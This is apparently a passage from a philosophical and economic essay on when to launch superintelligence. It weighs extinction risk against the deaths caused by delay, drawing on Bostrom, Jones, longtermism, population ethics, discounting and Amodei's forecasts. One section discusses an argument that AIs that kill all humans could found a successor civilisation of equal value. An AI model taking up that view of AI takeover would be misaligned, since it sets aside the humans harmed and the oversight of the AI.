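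Longer life raises the limits far more than wealth does. If the AI also cuts the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, raising the average lifespan from 100 to 200 years, the limits rise to 29.0% for γ = 2 and 26.5% for γ = 3. Jones describes this as a jump "from 4 percent to 25 percent or even more" in *At what point do we decide AI’s risks outweigh its promise?*, an article from SIEPR, the Stanford institute where he is a fellow.

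Most of the jump comes from a simple ratio. Jones discounts the future at 1% a year, and the 1% death rate raises the total to 2%. Halving the death rate lowers the total to 1.5%, which makes each person's future worth a third more. Losing a quarter of that higher value would cancel the gain. Longer lives can justify a risk of death in a way that money cannot, because the gain and the loss are both measured in years of life.

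Jones's planner also counts people born later, so the model does not strictly put the living first. But births enter the equations only by offsetting the discount rate. The limits would be the same if nobody were ever born and the planner discounted living people's future years at 1%, so they also apply to a person-affecting view. Births matter more when the discount rate falls. With infinite wealth and γ = 2, a very low rate cuts the limit from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI does not improve health, because more future is at stake. If AI halves death rates, the same change raises the limit from 30% to 91%, partly because the model includes a growing number of future people who would all live longer.

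These results don't support an immediate launch, for two reasons. Jones gives the planner no option to wait, and says delay may be best while the risk can still be lowered. Jones also treats a 10% chance of extinction as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population, but concedes that many people would consider extinction worse and want lower limits on the risk.

### Spending on safety for the sake of the living

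Jones (2025) argues in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* that a society that puts the living first still has good reason to spend on preventing extinction. US agencies value a statistical life at about $10 million, so removing a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 to each person, more than a year's income per head. If the danger lies within the next two decades, spending several per cent of national income each year could be justified even without counting the benefits to future generations.

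Jones then builds a model in which people give up some of their income for ten years to reduce a one-time risk. Jones first assumes that the risk is 1%, that spending can remove at most half of it, and that spending a whole year's national income would remove half of that removable part. The best level of spending is then 15.8% of national income a year. If only a fifth of the risk can be removed, the best level is 5.9%.

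The assumptions about how well spending works are guesses, so Jones ran 10 million simulations that varied them along with the size of the risk, the value of life and the time available. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of income. Spending at least 1% was worthwhile in 65% of the runs, and spending nothing was best in 33%, typically because the risk was tiny or money did little to reduce it. Giving weight to one future generation as large as the present population raised the average to 18.4%.

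The $10 million figure is based on people's choices about small risks, and a 1% chance of death is larger than most of those. The model also describes a typical American of about 40, whereas an 80-year-old has little reason to pay for protection against a disaster ten years away. Even so, the result shows that concern for people alive now is enough to justify spending large sums, if money can reduce the risk.

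Safety spending also eases the conflict between old and young, because it can shorten the wait before launch. In Bostrom's formula, if better-funded work made a 50% risk fall by half each year instead of by a tenth, the best wait for the average person would drop from 9.4 years to 3.9, and the risk at launch would drop from 19% to about 3%. An 80-year-old and a child would both prefer that to launching today or waiting a decade.

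### A bet that earlier generations might have taken

Critics object that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled humanity's future on a chance of living for centuries. One commenter on Bostrom's paper argued that if they had, humanity would probably have died out long ago.

The objection does not hold for hopeless bets. For someone with 40 years left, the go/no-go rule requires at least a 3% chance of success. An elixir that has a one-in-a-thousand chance of working and kills everyone if it fails falls far short. But an elixir with a 10% chance passes easily, since a tenth of 1,400 years is 140, well above 40. If people in 1800 had taken such an elixir, there is a 90% chance that nobody alive today would exist.

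A consistent defender of this view can accept that people in 1800 would have been right to do what was best for themselves, even if it meant that none of us were ever born. We would have no complaint, because we would never have existed. This reply is coherent, but it implies that losing all of history since 1800 would have given them no reason to hesitate. Anyone who finds that unbelievable already gives some weight to people who do not yet exist.

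The same commenter compared the person-affecting view to that of a sociopath who would kill anyone in the way of a goal. The comparison is unfair because the sociopath ignores other living people, whereas the person-affecting view counts them all equally. Some people who devote much of their lives to charity hold the view, partly because they think helping people who are suffering matters more than creating new happy people.

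Bostrom replied to the critics that the paper explores one moral view and does not endorse it as the whole truth. That view might be one voice in a "moral parliament", in which a person unsure about ethics gives several theories a share of the votes. The defence is reasonable, and philosophers often work this way. But some sentences in the paper, including the one recommending the surgery comparison, omit this qualification, and readers could easily take them as advice. Haggstrom calls the qualification a ready-made way to deny responsibility for reckless recommendations.

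### Killing 97% for certain

According to a footnote in Bostrom's paper, the chance of disaster can be read as the expected share of humanity that dies. One commenter used this reading to object to the paper's go/no-go rule. In the commenter's example, a technology is certain to kill 97% of people, chosen at random, and gives the other 3% another 1,400 years each. Every person has the same 3% chance of a long life as under a launch with a 97% risk of killing everybody. Both options get the same score under the rule and narrowly pass, yet almost everyone would regard the first as mass murder.

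The commenter added that anyone who cares even slightly about the future should prefer the certain killing to the gamble. The killing would leave about 250 million people who could rebuild, while the gamble would probably leave nobody. So if the killing is monstrous, the gamble can hardly be acceptable.

Bostrom replied that the go/no-go rule was never meant to show that such a risk is acceptable, and that the later models are more cautious. He also argued that killing people chosen by lottery may be wrong in a way that allowing technology to progress is not. Finally, he noted that the lottery leaves some people with centuries of life and others with nothing, which matters to those who care about equal outcomes as well as equal chances.

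The first reply helps least, because the later models also launch at substantial risks. If a 50% risk falls by 5% a year, the best time to launch under the formula is after about nine years, when the risk is still 32%. The matching certain loss would be nearly a third of humanity. The second reply is stronger against the comparison, but it creates a problem for Bostrom's case. If the difference between killing and allowing death matters, it also matters when we compare launching with delaying, because a launch that kills people looks more like killing, and deaths from old age during a delay look more like deaths we allow. Adding up expected years treats both the same way.

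The third reply also supports caution. Someone who dislikes unequal outcomes may find extinction more bearable than the lottery, but this gives them no reason to prefer extinction to waiting. The objection therefore shows that life expectancy alone doesn't capture everything the living could object to, but it doesn't refute the view that they have priority.

### Children and the survival of humanity

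Living people care about more than their own lifespans. Bostrom concludes that concern for younger and older relatives may roughly cancel out, but this counts only living relatives. It leaves out people's hopes for children they have not yet had and their wish for humanity to continue.

People disagree about how strong that wish is. The commenter who wanted more priority for the living pointed to falling birth rates, politics that almost always concerns people now alive, and the slow response to climate change as evidence that it is weak. In a survey by Stefan Schubert and colleagues, people asked in the plainest way did not regard extinction as uniquely bad. But governments plan nuclear waste storage for centuries ahead. One critic was confident that any politician would call it a catastrophe if everybody became infertile but lived happily until death, even though nobody would die sooner.

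Bostrom replied that governments come closer to benefiting their present citizens than to weighing all possible future people equally, and that they may even leave future generations worse off through debt. This is plausible, but the critic had not claimed that people weigh the future equally. People could give future generations some weight without giving them equal weight, and even a small weight greatly changes the best launch date.

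Another commenter calculated how much concern for future generations would delay launch. If the risk of extinction starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, the formula puts the best launch date about 8 months away, which gives the average person 1,120 more years of life. If people would give up a tenth of those years for the sake of future generations, leaving 1,008, they could wait 11 years, and the chance of extinction at launch would fall from about 19% to 6%. Giving up a tenth also made every launch date in Bostrom's main table at least four years later, so immediate launch was no longer best in any case. Giving up half made every date at least 28 years later.

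The real sacrifice would be smaller still, because the calculation uses Bostrom's constant hazard of 1/40, while the world's actual death rate is 0.76%. At that rate, the formula's best wait for this case is about 11 years, or a little less as today's population ages. The living as a whole would give up almost nothing by waiting that long, but the loss would fall mainly on the old, many of whom would die in those 11 years.

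### Other ways the choice could turn out

The models compare a long life, an ordinary life and death, but one commenter pointed out that a bad launch could also leave many people alive in permanent servitude, for instance under a few powerful people who control the AI. Others doubted this, since nobody would need human servants once machines did everything better. But the possibility affects people alive now, so it matters even on a person-affecting view. If 1,400 years of such a life were as bad as 1,400 good years are good, each percentage point of that risk would count as two points toward the 97% limit.

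Ordinary medicine might also extend life without superintelligence. In Bostrom's example, if people became confident that deaths from ageing would drop by 90% within five years, a 50-year wait for superintelligence would be no worse for them than a wait of less than ten years is now. A critic objected that Bostrom's paper considers many possible speeds of safety work but never estimates how likely such a medical breakthrough is. Bostrom answered that progress on ageing has been slow so far, and that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up. This possible speed-up is a reason to pause late rather than early, because by then the weaker systems could already be in use in medical research.

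### Whether the wait would ever end

A last objection is that a model that counts only the living would postpone the launch for ever. Suppose it recommends a three-year wait. A year later there is a new set of living people, with about 40 years left on average, so running the model again gives another three-year wait, and the same happens every year.

This argument is mistaken because it leaves out the safety work done during the year of waiting. After *s* years, the starting risk falls from *p*₀ to *p*₀ × e^(−*rs*). This lowers the logarithm in the formula by *rs*, and dividing by *r* gives a best wait of *t*\* − *s*. Each year of waiting therefore shortens the remaining wait by one year. With a 50% risk falling by 10% a year, the best wait is 9.4 years today and 8.4 years a year from now, when the risk is 45%. The best date stays the same even though some people have died and others have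 been born, as long as the average hazard and the pace of safety work don't change.

Bostrom describes two ways in which an endless delay could still happen. First, people tend to dread something bad far more when it is immediate than when it is distant, so they may postpone the launch each time the date arrives, like a swimmer who has decided to go in but keeps putting off the cold water. Second, the people in charge may always be healthy and middle-aged. Such people gain from waiting, and by the time they grow old, others like them have taken over.

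The formula shows how severe the second problem could become. As *m*₀ approaches *m*₁, the risk that people will accept shrinks towards zero and the best wait grows without limit. A government of 80-year-olds who thought only of their own lifespans would launch within a few years, but a government of healthy 25-year-olds who did the same would never launch, however safe the technology became, because success would not lower their death rate.

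## The view that future generations weigh most

People who give full weight to future generations would delay the launch much longer than most living people want. A government of healthy 25-year-olds would delay it indefinitely, but for its own members' sake. If humanity survives, nearly everyone who will ever live is still to be born, so a disaster that ended humanity would kill 8.2 billion people and prevent far more from being born.

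### Delay against extinction

The best-known version of this argument is Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003), written more than twenty years before the timing paper. Bostrom estimates how many possible lives are lost while the stars go unused. The local supercluster of galaxies has about 10^13 stars. If each could support 10 billion people, 10^23 people could live there at once. With lives of about a century, every century of delay in settling these stars loses 10^23 possible lives, or more than ten trillion a second. If computers could run conscious minds, the loss would be about 10^29 possible lives a second.

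Bostrom concludes that someone who wants the greatest total well-being should accept a delay of more than ten million years to lower the risk of extinction by one percentage point, even though these figures seem to favor hurrying. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a year's delay loses at most about a billionth of the future, while extinction loses all of it. Lowering the risk by one point is therefore worth a hundredth of the future, which is ten million years if the future lasts a billion.

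At that rate, a year's wait in the delay case is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by more than a ten-millionth of a percentage point. The 62 million deaths hardly affect the answer, because the delay loses that many possible lives in less than a hundred-thousandth of a second. Bostrom already noted in 2003 that a person-affecting view would have to balance safety against speed, and the 2026 model calculates that balance.

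### The case for strong longtermism

The philosophers Greaves and MacAskill (2021) argue in *The case for strong longtermism* that the most important feature of our actions is their effect on the far future, meaning everything from about a century ahead. More precisely, they claim that in the biggest decisions, such as how a society spends its money, any option close to the best overall is also close to the best for the far future, and does much more good there than in the near future.

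Their benchmark for helping people now is bednets against malaria, which save a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. They compare this with spending that lowers the risk of extinction or an equally bad outcome, using three estimates of how many people are still to come. The lowest, 10^14, is based on 10 billion lives a century for a million years on Earth, roughly as long as other mammal species last. The highest allows for space settlement and conscious computers.

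| Lives saved per $100 | 10^14 future people | 10^18 | 10^24 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bednets | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 0.00003 | 0.3 | 300,000 |
| Preparing for pandemics | 0.02 | 200 | 200 million |
| Making superintelligence safer | 100 | 1 million | 1 trillion |

On the lowest estimate, only the spending on superintelligence beats bednets, and it has the least evidence behind it. Greaves and MacAskill assume at least a 0.1% chance of an AI catastrophe this century and suppose that $1 billion would prevent 1% of such catastrophes. They acknowledge that no hard data support these numbers. The evidence for asteroid spending is much better, but that spending matches bednets only if there will be at least about 10^17 future people.

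### The delay case with a trillion unborn

The delay case does not need such large numbers. Suppose a trillion people will be born if humanity survives, which is about 120 times as many as are alive now, and that waiting a year does not change that number. The threshold is then

*d* = 62 million ÷ (8.2 billion + 1 trillion) ≈ 0.006 percentage points

Lowering the risk from 10% to 9.99% would justify the wait. With 10^14 future people, the threshold is about 0.00006 points.

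The same reasoning applies the next year, so the total wait can be long. Suppose a 10% risk falls by a tenth of its value each year. Someone who counts only the living would wait just under four years at today's death rate. Someone who also counts a trillion future people would wait about 49 years, until the risk had fallen to 0.06%. At today's death rate, about 3 billion people would die in that time, including nearly everyone now over 50. Bostrom's exchange rate gives a wait of about 150 years, and nobody now alive would live to see the end of it.

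These waiting times hold only if nothing else threatens humanity in the meantime. If other dangers carried a 0.1% risk of extinction each year, and a safe launch would remove that risk, the 49-year wait would shrink to about 22 years. For a longtermist, the main drawback of waiting is therefore exposure to these other dangers, and the deaths of old people hardly count.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, start with a model in which the yearly danger depends on how advanced technology is, so faster progress means less time at each dangerous level. If the danger eventually fades, faster progress makes survival more likely, but if it never fades, catastrophe is certain at any speed. Sending the world back to 1924 might lower the danger at first, but humanity would have to live through the nuclear standoffs again. They add that richer societies are willing to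 spend more on safety.

Their result applies when all technology speeds up together, including protective technology. It does not hold in general when a new technology is a single gamble, because hurrying only brings the gamble forward. The delay case is a single gamble that gets safer with work, so their model gives a good reason to worry about other dangers during the wait but only a weak reason to launch early.

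### Who is harmed by a bad future

Derek Parfit found that it is often as hard to identify a victim when we harm future people as when we prevent them from existing, even though harm seems like the simpler case.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* describes Parfit's main example. A community can conserve its natural resources or use them up. Using them up makes life slightly better for two centuries and much worse afterwards. The choice also changes whom people meet and when they have children. A child conceived a month later comes from a different egg and sperm and is a different person. Parfit asked how many of us could claim that we would have been born even if nobody had invented railways and cars. After two centuries, almost everyone alive would never have existed if the community had conserved. If their lives are still worth living, the choice was not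 worse for them.

On a person-affecting view, then, using up the resources seems to do those people no wrong. Some philosophers accept this, while others reply that an act can wrong people without making them worse off. Melinda Roberts argues that the puzzle rests on a misuse of probabilities. Before the choice, any particular person's chance of existing was tiny whichever policy the community picked, but if that person did come to exist, conservation would have given them a better life. Her reply has the advantage of keeping the idea that wrongs have victims.

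Most philosophers conclude, as Parfit did, that an outcome can be worse even if it is worse for nobody. This gives the unborn some weight, but less than longtermists need. It lets us compare one set of future people with a happier set of the same size, but it does not settle whether a future with people is better than one without them.

### The total view and the repugnant conclusion

The simplest theory that answers this is the total view, which ranks outcomes by the sum of everyone's well-being. Bostrom's argument uses it, and Greaves and MacAskill start from it. The total view implies that, however good people's lives are in one world, a world of lives barely worth living is better if it has enough people. Parfit called this the repugnant conclusion. For example, 10 billion people with wonderful lives that each score 80 have a total of 800 billion. A trillion people whose lives are barely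 worth living and score 1 have a total of a trillion, so the total view ranks their world higher. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion* reports that most attempts to avoid the conclusion have created new problems.

Giving up the total view is not enough to escape, because a series of steps that each look reasonable leads to the same place. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, gives a version with numbers. Karnofsky, in *Debating myself on whether “extra lives lived” are as good as “deaths prevented”*, compares three worlds:

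- World A has 5 billion people whose lives score 8 out of 10.
- World B has 5 billion at 8.1 and another 5 billion at 7.
- World C has 10 billion at 8.

B seems better than A, since the first 5 billion are better off and the others have good lives. C seems better than B, since half the people gain a lot and the other half lose very little. So C seems better than A, although it differs only in having more people. The argument seems almost as convincing if everyone in C scores 7.8, which is still above the average in B. Repeating these steps a few dozen times, lowering the score slightly each time, leads to an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living.

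The best-known alternatives also have problems. On the average view, a world with one very happy person is better than a world with billions of people who are slightly less happy. If everyone is in torment, adding people whose torment is slightly milder also counts as an improvement. On critical-level views, adding a life is a gain only if that life is better than some fixed level, so adding a few miserable people can be better than adding many whose lives are good but below that level. Budolfson and Spears (2022), in *Does the Repugnant Conclusion Have Important Implications for Axiology or for Public Policy?*, note that formal proofs rule out any theory that avoids the repugnant conclusion and keeps all the other principles people want. Arrhenius and Andersson (2022), in *The Repugnant Conclusion*, add that the problem arises for every theory on which well-being matters at all.

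The repugnant conclusion is a weaker objection to longtermism than it may seem. It compares a smaller, happier population with a huge, less happy one, whereas extinction would leave nobody. Someone can reject the total view and still think a trillion good lives are better than none. The average view implies the same if future lives would be better than the average life so far, and critical-level views do if those lives would be above the critical level. Few people want to ignore population size completely. *Population Ethics*, a chapter of an online textbook on utilitarianism, points out that almost everyone prefers our world of 8 billion to a world with one slightly happier person.

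### Whether adding happy people is neutral

A more serious challenge is the idea that adding happy people to the world is neither good nor bad. The philosopher Jan Narveson's slogan is that we favour making people happy but are neutral about making happy people. In *Should We Value Population?*, Broome (2005) measures the benefit of living on by comparing a longer life with a shorter one, much as the deprivation account does. This helps explain the slogan's appeal, since someone who never exists has no life to compare.

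Broome nevertheless thinks the intuition is false. Suppose a couple can have no child, a child whose life scores 7, or the same child with a life that scores 8. If adding a child is exactly neutral, having no child is as good as having the child at 7 and as good as having the child at 8. Having the child at 7 would then be as good as having the child at 8, which is plainly wrong.

One way out is to say that having the child and not having it cannot be ranked, meaning that neither is better and they are not equal. Broome replies that this kind of neutrality is "greedy". Suppose a policy harms living people and also leads to more births. The harm alone makes the world worse, but because the births cannot be ranked against their absence, the policy's overall result may no longer count as worse. The Edmond J. Safra Center for Ethics' *John Broome, "Weighing Lives"*, a report on one of Broome's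 lectures, explains that greedy neutrality threatens to undermine our judgements about every environmental or social policy that affects population.

Rabinowicz (2009), in *Broome and the intuition of neutrality*, defends the unrankable version and argues that greediness is acceptable. This is coherent, since a mixture of something bad and something unrankable might itself be unrankable. But it gives almost no help with the delay case. If waiting saves more living people and also makes a trillion births more likely, the births could leave us unable to judge that saving the living is better.

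### Happy lives and miserable lives

Most people think it is wrong to create a child who will suffer terribly throughout life. They also think that a couple who could have a happy child do nothing wrong by not having one. Philosophers call this pair of beliefs the asymmetry.

Karnofsky describes a large-scale problem for the asymmetry, the view that adding happy lives counts for nothing while adding miserable ones is bad. Suppose humanity's survival brings a 99% chance of a huge, flourishing civilisation and a 1% chance of an equally huge one whose people wish they had never existed. On this view, survival has only a downside, and we should hope for extinction. Even the flourishing civilisation would include some people with miserable lives. If one in a thousand of a trillion future people had such a life, lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would, on average, save about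 82 million living people and add 10 million miserable lives. With 10^14 future people, it would add a billion miserable lives, so a strict believer in the asymmetry might prefer the higher risk.

Hardly anybody accepts this conclusion. Karnofsky's utilitarian side infers that happy lives must make up for miserable ones at least in part. A milder version of the asymmetry, in which happy lives can cancel out miserable ones but count for nothing beyond that, also avoids the conclusion. On that version, extinction is neutral for the unborn as long as the future would have been good on balance, and the threshold in the delay case returns to 0.76 points.

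### If the unborn count for something but less

Many people want a view somewhere in between. In *Future people, the non-identity problem, and person-affecting principles*, Parfit (2017) proposed that an outcome is better in one way if it benefits people more in total, and better in another way if it benefits each person more. The proposal gives extra weight to large benefits for individuals, but Parfit didn't specify how to weigh the two against each other. Most mixed views also leave this open, so the table uses some example weights and gives the threshold in percentage points.

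| Weight of the unborn | 1 trillion future people | 100 trillion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Each counts as much as a living person | 0.006 | 0.00006 |
| Each counts a hundredth as much | 0.34 | 0.006 |
| Each counts a ten-thousandth as much | 0.75 | 0.34 |
| All together count as much as everyone now alive | 0.38 | 0.38 |

If each future person has a fixed weight, however small, a large enough number of them will again outweigh everyone alive today. A limit on their total weight prevents this. Someone who holds that humanity's whole future matters about as much as the 8.2 billion people now alive gets a threshold of 0.38, half the head-count figure, however many people might be born.

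Giving the future limited weight still changes some answers. A strict head count favoured launching at once when the risk was 30% and falling by half a point a year. If the future counts as much as the living, waiting is better at that level of risk when the risk falls by more than about 0.27 points a year, as it does here. But a limit on the future's weight means that nobody has to wait half a century to remove the last hundredth of a point of risk.

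### Benefits now and costs later

Nuclear waste and fossil fuels are easier cases in one way. About as many people will exist whatever we decide, so it matters much less whether adding happy people is good. The non-identity problem remains, however. *Energy policy and the further future* (Parfit, 1983) illustrates it with a country that chooses a cheap source of power and buries the waste where an earthquake releases radiation centuries later and kills thousands of people. Those people had good lives until the accident and would never have existed under a safer policy. Parfit held that the choice is still bad, because a safer policy would have led to other people being born and having better lives.

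Greaves and MacAskill make the same point about climate change. The economist Nicholas Stern's 2006 review for the British government projected that most of the damage would come after 2100, when nearly all the victims will be people not yet born. Any serious climate policy will also change which people are born. If a choice could not wrong people whose existence depends on it, governments would have little duty to cut emissions, which Greaves and MacAskill think is clearly false. A person-affecting view still gives some reason to act, since a child who is ten in 2026 can expect to live until about 2095, but it leaves out most of the damage.

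Later generations also inherit things that fossil fuels made possible, including industry, hospitals and scientific knowledge, so some of them may be better off overall than people are today. But the people who inherit the hospitals may not be the people who lose their land to the sea, which weakens this defence of fossil fuels. The defence is weaker still for buried nuclear waste, which stays dangerous far longer than most inherited wealth lasts. The American radiation standard for a proposed waste store at Yucca Mountain in Nevada covers a million years, but after the first 10,000 years it allows almost seven times the yearly dose.

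### Discounting the future

Governments usually compare costs at different dates using a social discount rate, a yearly percentage that sets how much less later costs count. An effect *t* years away is divided by (1 + rate)^*t*. The table shows how many deaths today would count as much as 1,000 future deaths.

| Discount rate | Deaths in 50 years | Deaths in 200 years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 951 | 819 |
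| 1% | 608 | 137 |
| 3% | 228 | 2.7 |
| 7% | 34 | 0.001 |

At a discount rate of 1% a year, about seven deaths 200 years from now count as much as one today. At 3%, it takes about 370. The 2003 American circular that is back in force tells agencies to use 3% and 7%, though it allows an extra calculation at a lower rate when a rule affects later generations. Even at 1%, the deaths of 8.2 billion people 2,000 years from now would count for about as much as 19 deaths today.

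Economists usually divide the rate into two parts:

discount rate = pure time preference + γ × growth in income

The second part reflects that later people will likely be richer. As in Jones, γ measures how quickly extra money loses its value. If incomes grow by 1.5% a year and γ is 2, this part alone is 3%. This is a sound reason to give less weight to a future flooded house, since a richer owner can replace it more easily, but not to a future death, because dying is no less bad for a rich person.

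Pure time preference means caring less about well-being simply because it comes later. Greaves and MacAskill report that moral philosophers almost universally reject it, and in one survey 38% of economists who specialise in discounting agreed that the rate should be zero. They also admit that even a modest positive rate would defeat their argument. One good reason for a small rate is that humanity may die out from another cause first, leaving nobody to harm. A 0.1% yearly chance of that would still leave 819 of the 1,000 deaths in expectation.

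Discounting also reduces the weight of the unborn in the delay case. Suppose that about 130 million people continue to be born each year forever. At a discount rate of 1% a year, all these people count as only 13 billion, and the threshold is 0.29 points. At 3%, they count as about 4 billion, and the threshold is 0.49 points. Someone who discounts lives therefore reaches a similar conclusion to someone who limits the value of the whole future, but for a poorer reason.

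### Tiny chances of vast numbers

When the possible gain is large enough, almost any chance of it outweighs everything else. Greaves and MacAskill estimate that a 0.01% chance of filling the Milky Way with people adds 10^32 to the expected number of future lives, so the rest of the forecast hardly changes the total. They consider a choice between saving 1,000 lives for certain and a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving 10^18. The gamble saves a thousand times as many lives on average, but it will almost certainly save nobody. Philosophers call a theory fanatical if it always recommends such gambles.

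Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas give the main reply to the charge of fanaticism. They describe a series that starts with a certain benefit and moves through gambles, each with a slightly lower chance of a much larger prize. Anyone who refuses the final gamble must at some step refuse to accept a slightly lower chance for any prize, however large, which also seems unreasonable. Greaves and MacAskill argue that society's chances of making a difference are not tiny. They estimate that $1 billion would have at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of preventing an AI catastrophe, and people wear cycle helmets to guard against smaller risks. A single donor's chance, though, might be one in ten billion. Greaves and MacAskill still think fanaticism is one of the most likely ways their case could fail.

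The objection applies to the end of a long wait, but not to waiting a year to cut a 10% risk to 9%. In the 45th of those 49 years, about 62 million people would die so that the risk could fall by about 1 in 11,000, which would save about 700,000 living people on average. The rest of the case for waiting that year would depend entirely on people who might never exist.

A related doubt is that nobody can predict effects so far ahead. Experts disagree about what a housing policy will do in twenty years, so forecasts over millions of years seem worthless. Greaves and MacAskill accept that the effects of most acts fade or become unpredictable, but reply that extinction is an exception because it is permanent. Their reply is a good one for extinction itself, but it does not make it easier to know which policies prevent extinction.

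### Extra lives and deaths prevented

Karnofsky's essay is a dialogue between a utilitarian and a non-utilitarian version of its writer. The utilitarian assumes a 1% chance that 10^18 people will live if all goes well. Lowering the risk of extinction by one part in 100 million would then be worth 100 million lives, while a very successful career spent helping people today might prevent 10,000 deaths. Choosing the career implies that a living person counts for more than 10,000 future ones.

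The non-utilitarian replies that giving someone a chance to exist does not benefit them. The utilitarian asks how you would feel if you learned that somebody had made a sacrifice to save your ancestors a thousand years ago. You would probably be glad to exist and might count your life among the good results. The example is appealing, but it works only because you already exist and can be glad, and if your ancestors had died, nobody would be disappointed at not having been born.

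The non-utilitarian then raises a harsher form of the repugnant conclusion. On the total view, a world with 10^18 people in terrible suffering, plus enough people with mediocre lives, is better than a world with 10^18 flourishing people. The utilitarian accepts this, arguing that every theory has some strange result. The non-utilitarian feels "tricked" and sees no need for a complete theory before giving money to prevent early deaths.

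Karnofsky sympathises with both. On these arguments alone, he would spend part of $1 billion on reducing the risk of extinction, but probably not most of it. He also thinks the danger from AI is large and neglected enough to deserve attention without appealing to enormous numbers. Refusing to choose a theory is reasonable for a donor, who can divide the money between causes, but harder in the delay case, where someone must launch or wait.

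### Whether AI successors could fill the future

One advocate of faster AI development argues that superintelligence differs from an asteroid that would kill everyone and leave no civilisation behind. AIs capable of killing all humans would presumably survive, build a civilisation of their own and perhaps spread to the stars. If their lives mattered as much as ours, the disaster would end 8.2 billion lives but not prevent the 10^23 that might follow. The advocate therefore counts only people alive now, and would accept a year's delay to lower the risk by ten points but not a decade's delay to lower it by one. Counting lives supports both choices, since 62 million people would die during a year's delay that saved about 820 million, while 620 million would die during a decade's delay that saved 82 million.

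The advocate compares a takeover by AI to the replacement of one generation by the next. Children do not usually kill their parents, so the comparison is a poor guide to how bad a takeover would be for people alive at the time. It is a fairer challenge to the total view, which counts well-being regardless of who has it. People who want their successors to be human need a reason other than total well-being, such as attachment to human culture or to their own descendants, and some of the advocate's critics openly say they have one.

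Other critics reply that AIs may not be conscious, in which case a galaxy full of them would contain no well-being. They add that the AIs might care about things that have no value. The advocate answers that nobody knows whether either worry is right, and that an AI civilisation could just as easily be better than ours as worse.

But uncertainty alone does not remove the unborn from the calculation. If a trillion future lives are at stake and an AI future would on average be half as good as a human one, the threshold in the delay case is about 0.012 points. Even if the AI future would be 99% as good, the threshold is 0.34 points, less than half the head-count figure. The advocate must assume that the two futures are almost exactly equal in value on average, or that the AI one is better. That is a strong assumption, but it is also a strong assumption that we can tell which future would be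 worse.

Greaves and MacAskill also expect a large population after a takeover, possibly made up mostly of AIs, but they argue that safety work can then improve how well future lives go, even if it does not change how many there are. Most views in population ethics imply that this is a gain, including many that are neutral about adding happy people. The exceptions are theories on which outcomes containing different people cannot be compared. So someone who is neutral about adding happy people may have more reason to guard against an AI takeover than against an asteroid that would kill just as many people.

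## Whether the benefits would reach people who are old now

The delay case assumes that a successful launch saves everyone at once, which raises the estimated benefit most for the old. Even if a superintelligence designed a cure for ageing on its first day, people would still have to test it, manufacture it and deliver it to billions of patients, and many 80-year-olds would die in the meantime. If this took long enough, the old would share the risk of the launch and get little from it.

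### How many 80-year-olds would live to see a cure

The American life table by Arias and colleagues gives the share of people who would still be alive after a given wait, at 2024 death rates.

| Age now | Alive after 5 years | After 10 years | After 15 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.3% |
| 60 | 95% | 88% | 79% |
| 70 | 90% | 76% | 56% |
| 80 | 74% | 44% | 17% |

Amodei writes in his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* that drug candidates typically take seven to eight years to pass American or European regulators. At 2023 death rates, 50% of 80-year-old men and 59% of 80-year-old women live at least another eight years, according to the Social Security Administration's *Actuarial Life Table*. If the drug then took two more years (an invented figure) to reach most patients, 44% of today's 80-year-olds would live to receive it. If researchers also needed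 five years to find the drug, 17% would.

These are averages, and the people who most need a cure are less likely to survive. For an 80-year-old who already has heart failure, the chance of being alive in ten years is well below 44%.

### What a lag does to the gamble

The first section described a treatment that would either give everyone another 100 years of life or kill everyone on the day of its release. Suppose a disaster would still kill everyone that day, but a successful treatment would take some years to reach people. The table shows the highest chance of disaster at which launching would still give a person more expected years of life than never launching.

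| Years from launch to treatment | 80-year-old | Ten-year-old |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 91% | 30% |
| 5 | 88% | 34% |
| 10 | 82% | 37% |
| 15 | 64% | 39% |

The lag makes the gamble worse for the 80-year-old, who may die before the treatment comes, and slightly better for the child, who will almost certainly live through the wait and then get the full 100 years in addition. The two are still far apart after 15 years, but much closer than at the start.

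A lag between the launch and the treatment gives an 80-year-old less reason to want the launch at all, but more reason to want it soon if it is going to happen. Suppose the choice is between launching now at a 10% risk and launching in a year at 9%, and the treatment arrives ten years after the launch. The 80-year-old has a 39% chance of getting it if the launch happens now and a 34% chance if it happens next year. That 5-point loss is larger than the 3 points they lost when the treatment came immediately, because the extra year of waiting now falls at age 90, when the yearly risk of death is about 14%.

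A lag between the launch and the treatment's arrival also changes who loses most from a delay. Postponing the launch by a year still causes roughly a year's worth of deaths, but the people who die are those the treatment would have saved in its first year. With a ten-year lag, many of them are about 70 today.

### The "compressed 21st century"

The best-known optimistic forecast comes from Dario Amodei, who trained as a biologist and now runs the AI company Anthropic. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he predicts that "powerful AI", meaning millions of copies of a system smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields, would make 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within 5 to 10 years.

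Amodei thinks that more than half of all progress in biology comes from perhaps one major discovery a year, usually a general tool such as the gene-editing technique CRISPR. A small number of researchers make these discoveries, often the same people repeatedly, and often years after they became possible. Biologists knew about CRISPR in bacteria in the 1980s, but nobody used it for general gene editing for another 25 years. This suggests that a shortage of talent is slowing discovery, and that AI could supply the talent and raise the rate of discovery at least tenfold. Amodei doubts that the rate could rise a hundredfold, because cells and animals take time to grow and some experiments can't start until others finish.

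Amodei argues that clinical trials need not prevent this, because they are slow mainly when drugs barely work. The average cancer drug adds a few months of life, and only a very large trial can detect so small a benefit. As a rule, a trial of a drug with twice the effect needs about a quarter as many patients. Regulators approved the Covid-19 vaccines in nine months, and Amodei expects drugs that work as well to take about a year from start to finish.

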